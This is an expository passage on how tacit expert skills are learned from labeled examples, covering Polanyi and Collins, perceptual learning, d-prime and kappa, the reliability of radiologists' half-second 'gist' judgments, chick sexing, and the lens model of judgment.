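# Learning concepts that experts recognize reliably but cannot articulate

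## Recognizing a category without being able to define it

A person has a tacit skill when they can sort cases correctly but cannot fully put into words how they do it. For example, most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, even after a haircut, but the features they can describe, such as dark hair and a longish nose, also fit thousands of strangers. Field naturalists call their version of this skill "jizz", which *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* describes as naming an organism correctly without having to study its diagnostic characteristics.

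People judge identity from faces very reliably, but only for faces they know, which is a narrower range than most people suppose. *Recognizing faces* (Young and Burton, 2017) describes a task in which participants sort 40 photographs, 20 each of two people, into one pile per person. Anyone who knows the two people makes two piles with little trouble. Participants who did not know them made between 3 and 16 piles, most often nine. They put both people into one pile in under 1% of trials, but they mistakenly split one person into several piles because they did not know how much that person's face could vary. Viewers learn this by seeing the person many times, and they do so for thousands of people. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimated from tests on 25 students that people know about 5,000 faces, with everyone tested falling between 1,000 and 10,000.

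Someone who can recognize a category reliably but can't define it has little to teach with except labeled examples, meaning cases together with the category each belongs to. Medical students learn to read X-rays partly from such examples, as entomologists do to name beetles. People may learn value-laden concepts such as cruel or fair in much the same way, and the learner may now be a neural network. Each kind of learner needs to be tested separately to find out what it learns from the examples and whether that lets it classify new cases correctly.

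### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the problem its best-known wording in a 1966 book: "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already discussed how this applies to faces. British police at the time kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, including many sets of eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness assembled a likeness, but the composite served as only one clue among others. Photographs can fail too. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognized the man only from a film of him walking.

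Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments; someone greeting a friend attends to the face and relies on its features. People can report what they attend to, but they have only a vague idea, or none, of what they rely on. If they shift their attention to it, their performance suffers. For example, someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound loses the sense of what it means.

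Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether "cannot tell" means not at this moment, not all at once, or not ever. Polanyi's evidence supports the weaker readings better than the strongest one. He cites an experiment in which nonsense syllables flashed up briefly and an electric shock followed some of them. Participants came to anticipate the shock, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Polanyi adds that in experiments of this type, people could readily observe the telling details once somebody had identified them. An expert's failure to explain a skill therefore shows only that it is unarticulated, meaning that nobody has yet put it into words. The skill may still be articulable, meaning that someone could state it well enough for another person to apply it.

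### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than necessary, and divides it into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. The expert may be keeping it secret, or may not have realized that the learner needs to be told. Collins's example, retold in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), comes from laboratories that were trying to copy a new carbon-dioxide laser in the 1970s. The circuit diagram showed a lead joining a capacitor to the top electrode. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so newcomers naturally stood it on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short and its inductance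 low, as the laser required. A group could follow this practice without understanding why it worked, and physicists later stated the reason in a sentence.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for this: a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by applying that formula, though a robot with faster reactions might.

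Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a group. Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's 2010 book classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic tacit knowledge and riding through traffic as collective. Another example is what counts as clean or dirty, which *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) lists among the things children begin to absorb in the family. Experts also rely on collective tacit knowledge. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them praised its clear figures and professional writing, but they still recognized it as fringe science and declined to follow it up. Their reasons were that they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations ran in a closed circle, and the style was off. Some of these reasons look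 like rules a clerk could apply, but Collins and Thorne point out that nobody knows how much self-citation is too much, and that their own paper cites Collins a great deal.

Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but that there is no foreseeable way to do so for collective tacit knowledge. He also insists that the three usually occur together in a single activity. For instance, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable still depends on collective knowledge.

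Both ends of this scheme have drawn objections. Thornton doubts that the laser builders knew anything about the lead, since they seem to have kept it short only as a by-product of copying, without responding to its length. Researchers can test any supposed skill for this problem by changing the feature and seeing whether the judgment changes. At the other end, Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a fully social account of how people understand and interpret one another would explain everything Collins wants the "collective" part to explain. If Turner is right, researchers should measure agreement within a group of experts rather than assume it.

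### Why the expert is silent

A teacher needs to know what prevents the expert from stating the concept in a usable form, and Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge match the possible obstacles only roughly.

Sometimes experts can't explain a skill because nobody has tried to put it into words. This was true of the lead on the laser, and nobody can rule it out in advance for any skill that seems mysterious, including sorting day-old chicks by sex. In such cases, a few well-chosen questions or experiments may save a learner from having to study hundreds of examples.

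In other cases, there are too many cues, or they depend too much on one another. People tell a man's face from a woman's using the distances between points on the face, how much the eyes and lips contrast with the skin, the shapes of features, and hair. According to *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, each cue is unreliable alone, but people combine them quickly and robustly. The cues are easy to list, but a list without their relative weights doesn't help a beginner much.

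A further difficulty is that cues depend on one another. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, illustrates this with Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. The best angle of his wrist depends on the gap between the bones at that point, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous stroke. Cheng concludes that such knowledge is impossible in principle to write down. That conclusion is too strong, because Polanyi's bicycle formula relates speed, angle and radius continuously and still fits on one line. Interdependence does rule out a checklist in which each cue has a fixed weight regardless of the others. It can also make an accurate statement too long or too slow for a person to apply. These limits are enough to make examples the better teaching material, even if the knowledge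 could in principle be written down.

The remaining obstacle arises when a community's practice sets the standard. Whether a label is right then depends on what the members accept, so an outsider could study the cases indefinitely and still not learn what makes a label right. Examples labeled by competent members teach the standard, but they can go out of date because the members can change their minds.

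### What practice changes in the perceiver

Psychologists study much of this as perceptual learning, which Eleanor Gibson, a psychologist, defined as a long-lasting change in perception that results from practice or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) uses her definition and shows what each part of it excludes. After someone stares at a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to move, but the effect fades within seconds, so it isn't long-lasting. A concertgoer who learns that a symphony movement is a scherzo, but hears it exactly as before, has changed a belief and not a perception. Cataract surgery changes perception permanently, but involves no learning. Gibson's definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement in every setting, and the encyclopedia reports an argument by Ransom and Goldstone that gains from training can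 become liabilities outside the setting that produced them.

Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, divide the effects of perceptual learning into discovery and fluency. Discovery means finding out which information matters for a classification. A child who has met several dogs can soon classify a new one, so the child must have picked up something common to dogs and learned to ignore the rest. Fluency means extracting that information faster and with less effort. In their classroom example, students midway through a first algebra course could put the rule into words but could not yet see the answer right away, the reverse of what happens in face recognition. They solved equations such as x + 4 = 12 with about 80% accuracy but took an average of 28 seconds on each.

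The term refers to a change in how a perceiver perceives, so it does not cover every tacit skill. The physicists who set aside the fringe paper were drawing on years of talking with colleagues, and nothing suggests that their eyesight had changed. The term also does not automatically apply to a neural network that gets better at assigning labels.

### The learning problem in symbols

The following notation lets us compare very different learners. Let x be a case and y its correct label. A training set is a collection of n labeled examples, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ). From these the learner arrives at a rule f, which gives a label f(x) for any case x, including cases the learner has never seen. The tester then shows the learner each x from a test set of further pairs, keeps y hidden, and counts how often f(x) equals y. A person's f isn't written down anywhere, so the tester knows it only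 through the person's answers. With a neural network, the tester can inspect the numbers that make up f but may still be unable to read a rule out of them.

Success on the training set is weak evidence that someone has learned the concept, because a learner who memorized every pair would also score perfectly and might be unable to judge a new case. Research on faces had this problem. In the laboratory studies that Young and Burton review, people who had looked at unfamiliar faces for a few seconds each were very good at picking them out later, while real witnesses were identifying the wrong suspects. In 1982 the psychologist Vicki Bruce pointed out that the results differed because the laboratory tests reused the same photographs, so they measured memory for pictures as much as recognition of faces.

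To count how many faces people know, Jenkins and colleagues showed participants two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures, in separate sessions, and counted a face as known only if the participant recognized both. On average, participants reported recognizing 1,145 people in one session and 1,211 in the other, but only 775 in both. About a third of the people they reported recognizing in one photograph were not recognized in the other.

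Transfer is correct judgment on cases outside the training set. How much a test of transfer shows depends on where its cases come from. If the training and test cases all come from one source, such as one hospital's scanner or one summer's bird-watching, a good score is evidence that the learner will judge further cases from that source correctly, but much weaker evidence about cases from any other source.

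### Three grades of novelty

Let x now be a pair of photographs and y be "same person" or "different people". Suppose the viewer has learned an actor's face from a dozen films.

Another pair of stills from those films is a *new instance*, an unseen case of the same kind as the training cases. A picture of the same actor in bad light, or with an expression never seen on screen, is a *familiar kind under changed conditions*. Two photographs of a stranger are an *out-of-distribution case*, or unfamiliar case, which differs systematically from everything in training.

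Young and Burton report that recognition depends on how familiar a face is. People easily recognize well-known faces in new photographs, even badly degraded ones. When they have seen a face in only one photograph, their performance falls quickly as the test photograph differs more from it, however thoroughly they learned the original. When asked to find a stranger's face in an array of ten, or to say that it was absent, people were wrong about 30% of the time, even though both photographs were taken on the same day and stayed in view. Working passport officers made about 10% errors when checking photographs against live volunteers, and experienced officers did no better on average than new recruits. This is probably because each person's face varies in its own way. Lighting and pose affect everyone's photographs, but the variation that remains after removing such effects is highly specific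 to each person, so learning how one face varies helps little in recognizing another.

Chest X-rays provide a medical example of the lowest grade. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained novices over four sessions to say which of two images contained a tumor. The improvement carried over to images the novices had not seen. Images from an unfamiliar machine would test the second grade, and a disease absent from the training set would test the third.

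A case's grade of novelty depends on the learner's history as well as on the case itself. Bad light, for example, is not new to someone who trained in it. The borders between grades are also blurred, especially for tacit skills, because if nobody can list the features a judgment relies on, nobody can be certain which changes are harmless.

### Accuracy, chance and d-prime

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases on which f(x) equals y. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score someone would get without being able to tell the categories apart. The chance level is 50% with two equally common categories and 10% with ten. If one category is much more common than the rest, a judge can score well by naming it every time.

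Accuracy also lumps together two different mistakes. Suppose the task is to spot tumors. The hit rate H is the share of tumor images that the judge calls tumors, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of healthy images that the judge also calls tumors. The sensitivity index d′, pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. A judge whose hit rate equals the false-alarm rate has a d′ of zero and is not discriminating.

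The formula assumes that each image gives the judge some amount of evidence for a tumor. This amount varies along one bell curve for tumor images and another for tumor-free images, with the same spread but a higher average for tumor images. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The judge says "tumor" whenever the evidence passes a personal cutoff. A judge who is equally good at telling the images apart but uses a higher cutoff might have only 5% false alarms and about 52% hits. The d′ is still about 1.68, but accuracy on an even mix of images is 73% instead of 80%.

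Young and Burton describe a supermarket study that shows how far the two scores can diverge. Cashiers knew that some shoppers were carrying false photo cards, and the best performer stood to win a bonus. They challenged about 10% of the shoppers with valid cards and accepted 64% of the false cards whose photo looked somewhat like the shopper. If a challenged false card counts as a hit, their hit rate was 36% and their false alarm rate was about 10%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.92. If one card in a hundred were false, these cashiers would be right about 89% of the time, while a cashier who accepted every card would be right 99% of the time.

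## Checking that the experts' judgments are reliable

Accuracy and d′ both compare a judge's answers with the correct label y. But when an expert supplies the labels, y is only the expert's opinion. If the expert unknowingly sorts cases by an irrelevant cue, students trained on those labels will learn to sort by it too. A teacher therefore has to check the expert's judgments before choosing any examples.

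Learners trained on an expert's judgments do avoid some of the expert's mistakes. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, estimating the weight the clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike the clinicians, a formula always gives the same answer for the same profile. Training can therefore remove random errors, but consistent errors remain because nothing in the labels distinguishes them from the concept.

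Experts can feel sure of judgments that are unreliable, so asking how sure they are can't replace checking. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

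### Agreement with an independent outcome

An outcome label comes from a later fact that does not depend on the expert, such as a biopsy result. It is the strongest check because it can show that an expert is wrong even when every colleague agrees with the expert.

Researchers have used outcome labels to test a skill that sounds doubtful. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told the Boston radio station WBUR (2016) that experts who search images for a living often report feeling "I just know it's bad" as soon as an image appears. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) cites some older evidence for this, a 1975 experiment in which viewers judged chest X-rays with 70% accuracy after seeing each for a fifth of a second.

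*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 49 breast radiologists. In one of them, 15 radiologists saw 120 images of single breasts for half a second each. A third of the images showed a subtle sign of cancer, a third came from healthy women, and a third showed the tumor-free breast of a woman with a tumor in the other breast. After each image, the radiologist clicked where an abnormality was most likely to be and rated how abnormal the image was.

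The radiologists told cancerous breasts from healthy ones with a d′ of 1.16, and the breasts opposite the cancerous ones from healthy ones with a d′ of 0.59. With a neutral cutoff and an even mix of images, a judge with those scores would be right about 72% and 62% of the time. When the radiologists clicked on the tumor's location, they were no more accurate than chance, so they probably did not get these results by happening to glance at the tumor. In another experiment, 11 radiologists saw only small squares of tissue, each about an eighth of a breast. The d′ was 1.47 for squares containing the tumor, 0.33 for squares from elsewhere in the same breast, and 0.40 for squares from the opposite breast.

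Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for cancer, so the radiologists might have been judging only density. Two other radiologists rated the density of every image, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the abnormality ratings. However, density alone would have done about as well as the radiologists did on the opposite breasts, and Evans and colleagues accept that a larger study might still find a link. The useful information seems to lie in fine texture. Removing the coarse detail from the images barely changed d′, but removing the fine detail lowered it to 0.26.

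*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) also tested mammograms from women whose cancer appeared only at a later screening. Its 23 readers saw 200 images, 40 from each of five groups, for half a second each. Readers were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from an affected woman gets a worse rating than one from a healthy woman, with 0.5 as chance. The median AUC was about 0.81 for visible cancers, 0.65 for the breast opposite a cancer, and 0.56 for earlier images in which specialists could find no sign of cancer even in hindsight. The last figure is close to chance, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) again found a weak signal, and the first impressions of radiologists who could look for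 as long as they liked were no more accurate than those of radiologists who had half a second.

These results show that the hunch carries information, but not what the radiologists are responding to or that anyone should diagnose this way. In one comparison that Raat and colleagues cite, radiologists reached a d′ of about 1 after seeing the images for a quarter of a second and 1.9 when they could study them freely.

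Checking judgments against outcomes can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands, and so infected them. His predictions would have scored very well because he was causing the illness he predicted.

Negative cases are also hard to confirm, since doctors seldom biopsy a breast that looks healthy. Brennan and colleagues therefore took their normal images from women who were still free of cancer two years later. Laboratory tests also contain a much higher share of cancers than clinical screening does, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the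 share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Cancers make up 1% or less of screening cases, so a radiologist's score on a test where half the images show cancer may overstate the share of cancers they catch at work.

### Agreement with other experts

For many skills, no outcome is available to check the experts' judgments against, so the natural next step is to give several experts the same cases. Suppose two experts judge 100 cases as follows.

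| | Expert B: yes | Expert B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: yes** | 4 | 5 |
| **Expert A: no** | 5 | 86 |

They agree on 90 cases, which sounds impressive. But each says "no" to 91 cases out of 100, so they would agree most of the time even if they answered at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The chance that both experts say "yes" is 0.09 × 0.09, and the chance that both say "no" is 0.91 × 0.91, so pₑ is about 0.836. Kappa is therefore 0.064 / 0.164, or about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This low figure reflects the experts' agreement on only 4 of the 14 cases that at least one of them called "yes".

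Kappa depends heavily on the mix of "yes" and "no" cases. If the same two experts had agreed on 45 "yes" cases and 45 "no" cases and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying "yes" to five of them, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from studies with different mixes can therefore mislead.

High agreement among experts may reflect a shared skill or a shared mistake. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts who gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Scouts who favored the same looks would agree with one another and misjudge the same players. Experts with the same teachers are especially likely to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of experts who trained separately.

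Low agreement doesn't prove a lack of skill either. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers 160 mammograms for half a second each. The readers' average AUC for telling cancers from normal images was 0.73, well above chance. Yet the median weighted kappa between pairs of readers, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close, was only 0.35, with a range of −0.02 to 0.63. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement across the whole group, was just 0.11.

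### Agreement with oneself

Some of that disagreement may come from inconsistency within each expert rather than differences between experts. An expert who sees the same case twice may give two different answers. If so, even two experts with the same concept would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers.

Self-agreement also limits how accurate an expert can be. Suppose an expert answers the same yes-or-no question twice, with probability p of being right each time, and does not remember the first answer. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.9, that is 82%, so an expert who repeats only 82% of their answers can be right at most 90% of the time. High self-agreement does not show that an expert is accurate, since someone who calls every image normal is perfectly consistent.

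Gandomkar and colleagues had every reader return after about seven weeks, long enough to forget most of the images, and rate the same 160 mammograms in a new order. The average AUC barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. But the median reader's kappa with their own earlier ratings was only 0.48, so readers were about as accurate as before while picking out partly different images. Much of the disagreement between readers therefore came from each reader's own inconsistency. The most accurate third of readers agreed with themselves more than the rest did, but they didn't agree with one another any more than the rest did.

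When the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings for each image, the averages from the two rounds matched almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is an exact repeat. The images must have some stable property that the group detects but a single reader often misses in one look. This is a good reason to collect and average several judgments per case when building a training set, although averaging can't remove an error that all the experts share.

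High abnormality ratings were also much more trustworthy than low ones. On average, the 20 images a reader rated most abnormal in a session included 11 visible cancers and 2 normal images, while the 20 rated least abnormal included 5 visible cancers and 4 normal images. A learner could therefore use the experts' high ratings as labels, but would learn very little from their low ones.

### Where to expect reliable experts

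It helps to know in advance which experts are likely to pass these tests. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose fast judgments were good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argue that intuition deserves trust under two conditions.

The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, whether or not the expert can name them. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses. A share price already reflects any public information that could have predicted it, so a stock picker has no valid cues to recognize. The expert also needs long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous. A psychotherapist may soon learn how a patient took a remark, but gets little evidence about the patient's long-term progress, and gets it late.

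Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they were studying different fields. Decision researchers had mostly looked at behavioral fields such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at static ones such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report that his review found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, so it makes more sense to check experts on each task than to trust or distrust a whole profession. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that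 expertise appears only under conditions that can be specified.

Screening radiologists meet these conditions only in part. Mammograms contain valid cues, but a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for years, if ever. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained novices on the half-second task. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, they note that radiologists' accuracy at the task correlates with the number of cases they read per year and not with their years of experience, which fits the emphasis on practice. Gandomkar and colleagues offer weaker support. They found that accuracy correlated modestly with weekly caseload and with the number of biopsies a reader had recently performed, but these were the only significant results among 39 correlations, and chance alone would produce about two.

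The conditions indicate where skill is likely, but they are no substitute for a test, because it is often hard to tell beforehand whether an environment is regular. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began a long study of political forecasters, it was not obvious how well they would do. Fifteen years later, it was clear that the experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

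### When consensus is the only standard

A consensus label records what experts agree on, with no independent check that they are right. Once that label becomes the standard, comparing experts with each other can't test whether they are right, because a judgment counts as right if it matches the consensus. Asking an expert to judge the same case twice can still reveal noise, but neither comparison can reveal a mistake that the experts share.

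A learner trained and graded on consensus labels also can't get credit for doing better than the experts. In the mammogram studies, specialists would have labeled the opposite breasts and the earliest images normal, so a radiologist who rated them as suspicious would have been marked as raising false alarms. Only the biopsies, in the other breast or years later, showed that those ratings contained information.

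Discarding every case on which the experts disagree, as people who build training sets are often tempted to do to clean up consensus labels, can remove most examples of a rare category and inflate measures of agreement and accuracy. In the kappa example, it would remove 10 of the 14 cases that either expert called "yes", but only 10 of the 96 that either called "no". The experts' agreement on the remaining 90 cases would be 100% by construction. A learner that was right on 95% of the agreed cases and 60% of the disputed ones would be 91.5% accurate over all 100 cases, but would score 95% if tested only on the agreed ones.

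Keeping only the cases that experts agree on may discard the ones that matter most. Gandomkar and colleagues used 40 visible cancers from a screening program in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In each case, one of the two had missed the cancer, so this filter would have removed all 40.

It is safer to keep the disputed cases, record how many experts chose each label, and report the learner's results on those cases separately. A later diagnosis may show which expert read a mammogram correctly, but there may be no later evidence to settle a disagreement about whether an act was cruel. In that disagreement, the minority may be applying a different standard rather than misjudging the act.

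## Finding out how much of the skill can be put into words

Once experts have proved reliable, a teacher can look for a rule behind their judgments. Researchers found such a rule for sexing day-old chicks, which philosophers and psychologists often cite as a skill that experts can't explain.

### How the sexers learned

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan worked out how to tell the sexes apart within hours of hatching. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, presses its vent open, and looks at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second.

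For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had sexed chicks full time for an average of 24 years. At their best, they sorted about 960 chicks an hour with over 99% accuracy. These are the sexers' own figures, but they are believable because employers paid for each correctly sorted chick and kept careful records.

As trainees, the sexers sorted live birds and experts checked the results. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. This sounds close to label-only training, in which learners find out the right category but not why it is right. On average, the sexers took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, sorting about a million birds a year. They spent much of the extra time learning rare "types" of bead. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were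 over a thousand.

Chick sexers showed doubtful birds to one another and settled disagreements by cutting the bird open to find out its sex. Their pay explains why they took this trouble. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with 95% accuracy lost 80 cents on every 100 chicks and needed about 97.2% to break even.

### A minute of instruction

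Biederman first saw pictures of chick genitals in a book by the psychologist Eleanor Gibson. He studied them on and off for almost two decades without working out how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar then showed the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the parts that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a male's bead bulges outward, while a female's is flat or curves inward. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had put part of the rule into words before anyone wrote it down.

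To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar had 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing sort 18 of these pictures by sex. The participants knew that half the chicks were male, and they got no feedback. One group then spent about a minute reading instructions to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. They were to answer "male" if the swelling there was round like a ball or a watermelon, and "female" if it was flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then sorted the same pictures again in a new order.

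The novices averaged 60.5% correct at first, and those who read the sheet averaged 84% afterward. Novices who sorted the pictures again without the sheet fell from 59% to 54%, so the improvement did not come from practice. The five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures.

The researchers also compared which pictures each group found hard. They calculated the share of people in each group who got each picture right, and then correlated these shares across the 18 pictures, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation between novices and professionals rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 after them. A rule can produce correct answers without being the one the experts use, but the instructed novices and the professionals also made similar mistakes, which suggests that the professionals were judging the shape of the bead too. In one picture of a female,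 for example, the camera angle made an inward curve look like a bulge, and all five professionals called it a male. Misleading shading would make a picture hard for anybody, though, which may explain some of the correlation.

### How far the result goes

The experiment shows that an important part of the skill could be put into words all along, but it does not establish that a minute of reading can replace years of practice, or even that the instructed novices were better than the professionals at anything beyond these pictures.

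The pictures came from articles published in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type was in a sample of 10,000 chicks, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. The professionals' score was still well below their usual accuracy, probably because photographs lack information they rely on. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. None of the professionals had seen pictures of chick genitals before, and most had reservations about judging from these.

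A more serious limitation is that the rule came from the same 18 pictures used to test it. Carlson marked the pictures, the researchers found the contrast in them, and the novices then applied it to them, so their score, like any score on a training set, may overstate how well the rule works on new cases. The rule has some independent support, because sexers already talked of round and pointy beads, and Carlson agreed with it based on a lifetime of examining other birds. But the experiment did not test the novices on new chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals on the job, which also requires deft handling of the bird.

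They also doubted that the rule covered every bird. The bead's shape is not apparent on some rare types, and they suggested that professionals recognize these types by features that don't matter on ordinary birds. If so, a short rule handles the common birds, and the rest of the skill consists of many exceptions that sexers learn one at a time. The researchers proposed an album of rare types with the telling features marked. This was an early suggestion of feature highlighting, which later studies of training tested.

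The rule was also unusually easy to use. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and degree of curvature change with the viewpoint, and people judge them slowly and inaccurately. Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example of such a cue. In a set of seven tanks, only the Warsaw Pact models had a turret with a completely rounded rear, so one sentence is enough to sort all seven. A skill that depends on slight differences in proportion may be much harder to teach this way, even after someone has found the right words.

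### Whether experts see a whole or its parts

Some sexers would deny that they use any particular feature. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Bird-watchers make similar claims about jizz. If these experts respond to an overall look with no separate parts, asking them where they look won't help.

Horsey (2002) argues in *The art of chicken sexing* that such recognition depends on separate cues that experts cannot observe themselves using. His main evidence is an analogy with reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognize whole words at a glance. In experiments from the 1980s, the psychologist Guy Van Orden and colleagues asked people a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then showed them a word. People often wrongly said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have been turning letters into sounds without being aware of it.

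The analogy shows that a feeling of seeing the whole is poor evidence about how recognition works. It gives weaker support to the idea that sexers and bird-watchers use separate cues, because letters are distinct units that an experimenter can swap one at a time, and the parts of a bead or a bird's outline are not. The matching errors on the chick pictures support Horsey more directly, although they come from photographs and the sexers were describing fast work with live birds.

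Horsey also suggests why farmers kept poultry for millennia without picking up the skill. He argues that people can learn cues without noticing, but only if they attend to the right feature, and nothing about a chick naturally draws attention to the bead. In his account, training directs attention to the bead, and unconscious learning can then take over. The chick experiment fits the claim that training works by directing attention. It did not test whether unconscious learning follows, because novices who had just read the sheet could apply the rule deliberately.

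Horsey's description of the training differs from what the five professionals remembered. He says that teachers show and discuss rare or confusing birds and point out the cues, and he mentions two-year courses at the Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School in Japan. Each account may be true of different teachers. An expert checking a trainee's birds could also have pointed at a bead and made a remark that the trainee no longer remembered decades later. This matters because philosophers like to use chick sexing as an example of learning from bare labels. If teachers were pointing at the bead, the months of practice are much weaker evidence of what people can learn from labels alone.

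### Modeling a judge

Chick sexing depended mostly on a single cue, but many other experts combine several cues and can't say how much weight they give to each. Researchers can estimate the weights from an expert's answers, usually with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. The model treats both the expert's judgment and the fact being judged as weighted sums of the same cues.

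Suppose a trader rates melons for sweetness from their weight, their color and their sound when tapped, and someone later cuts them open and measures the sugar. Call the cues X₁ to Xₖ, the trader's rating Yₛ and the measured sweetness Yₑ. Then

Yₛ = u₁X₁ + u₂X₂ + … + uₖXₖ + εₛ

Yₑ = v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ + … + vₖXₖ + εₑ

The u's are the weights that best reproduce the trader's ratings, and the v's are the weights that best predict the sugar. Each ε is whatever its weighted sum leaves over. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the lens model equation, which breaks the trader's accuracy into parts:

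rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every letter in it is a correlation:

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the ratings and the measured sweetness.
- Rₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the measured sweetness and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is low if the cues tell little about sugar.
- Rₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the trader's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is low if the trader is erratic or uses something that the sum omits.
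- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the trader weights the cues roughly as the sugar requires.
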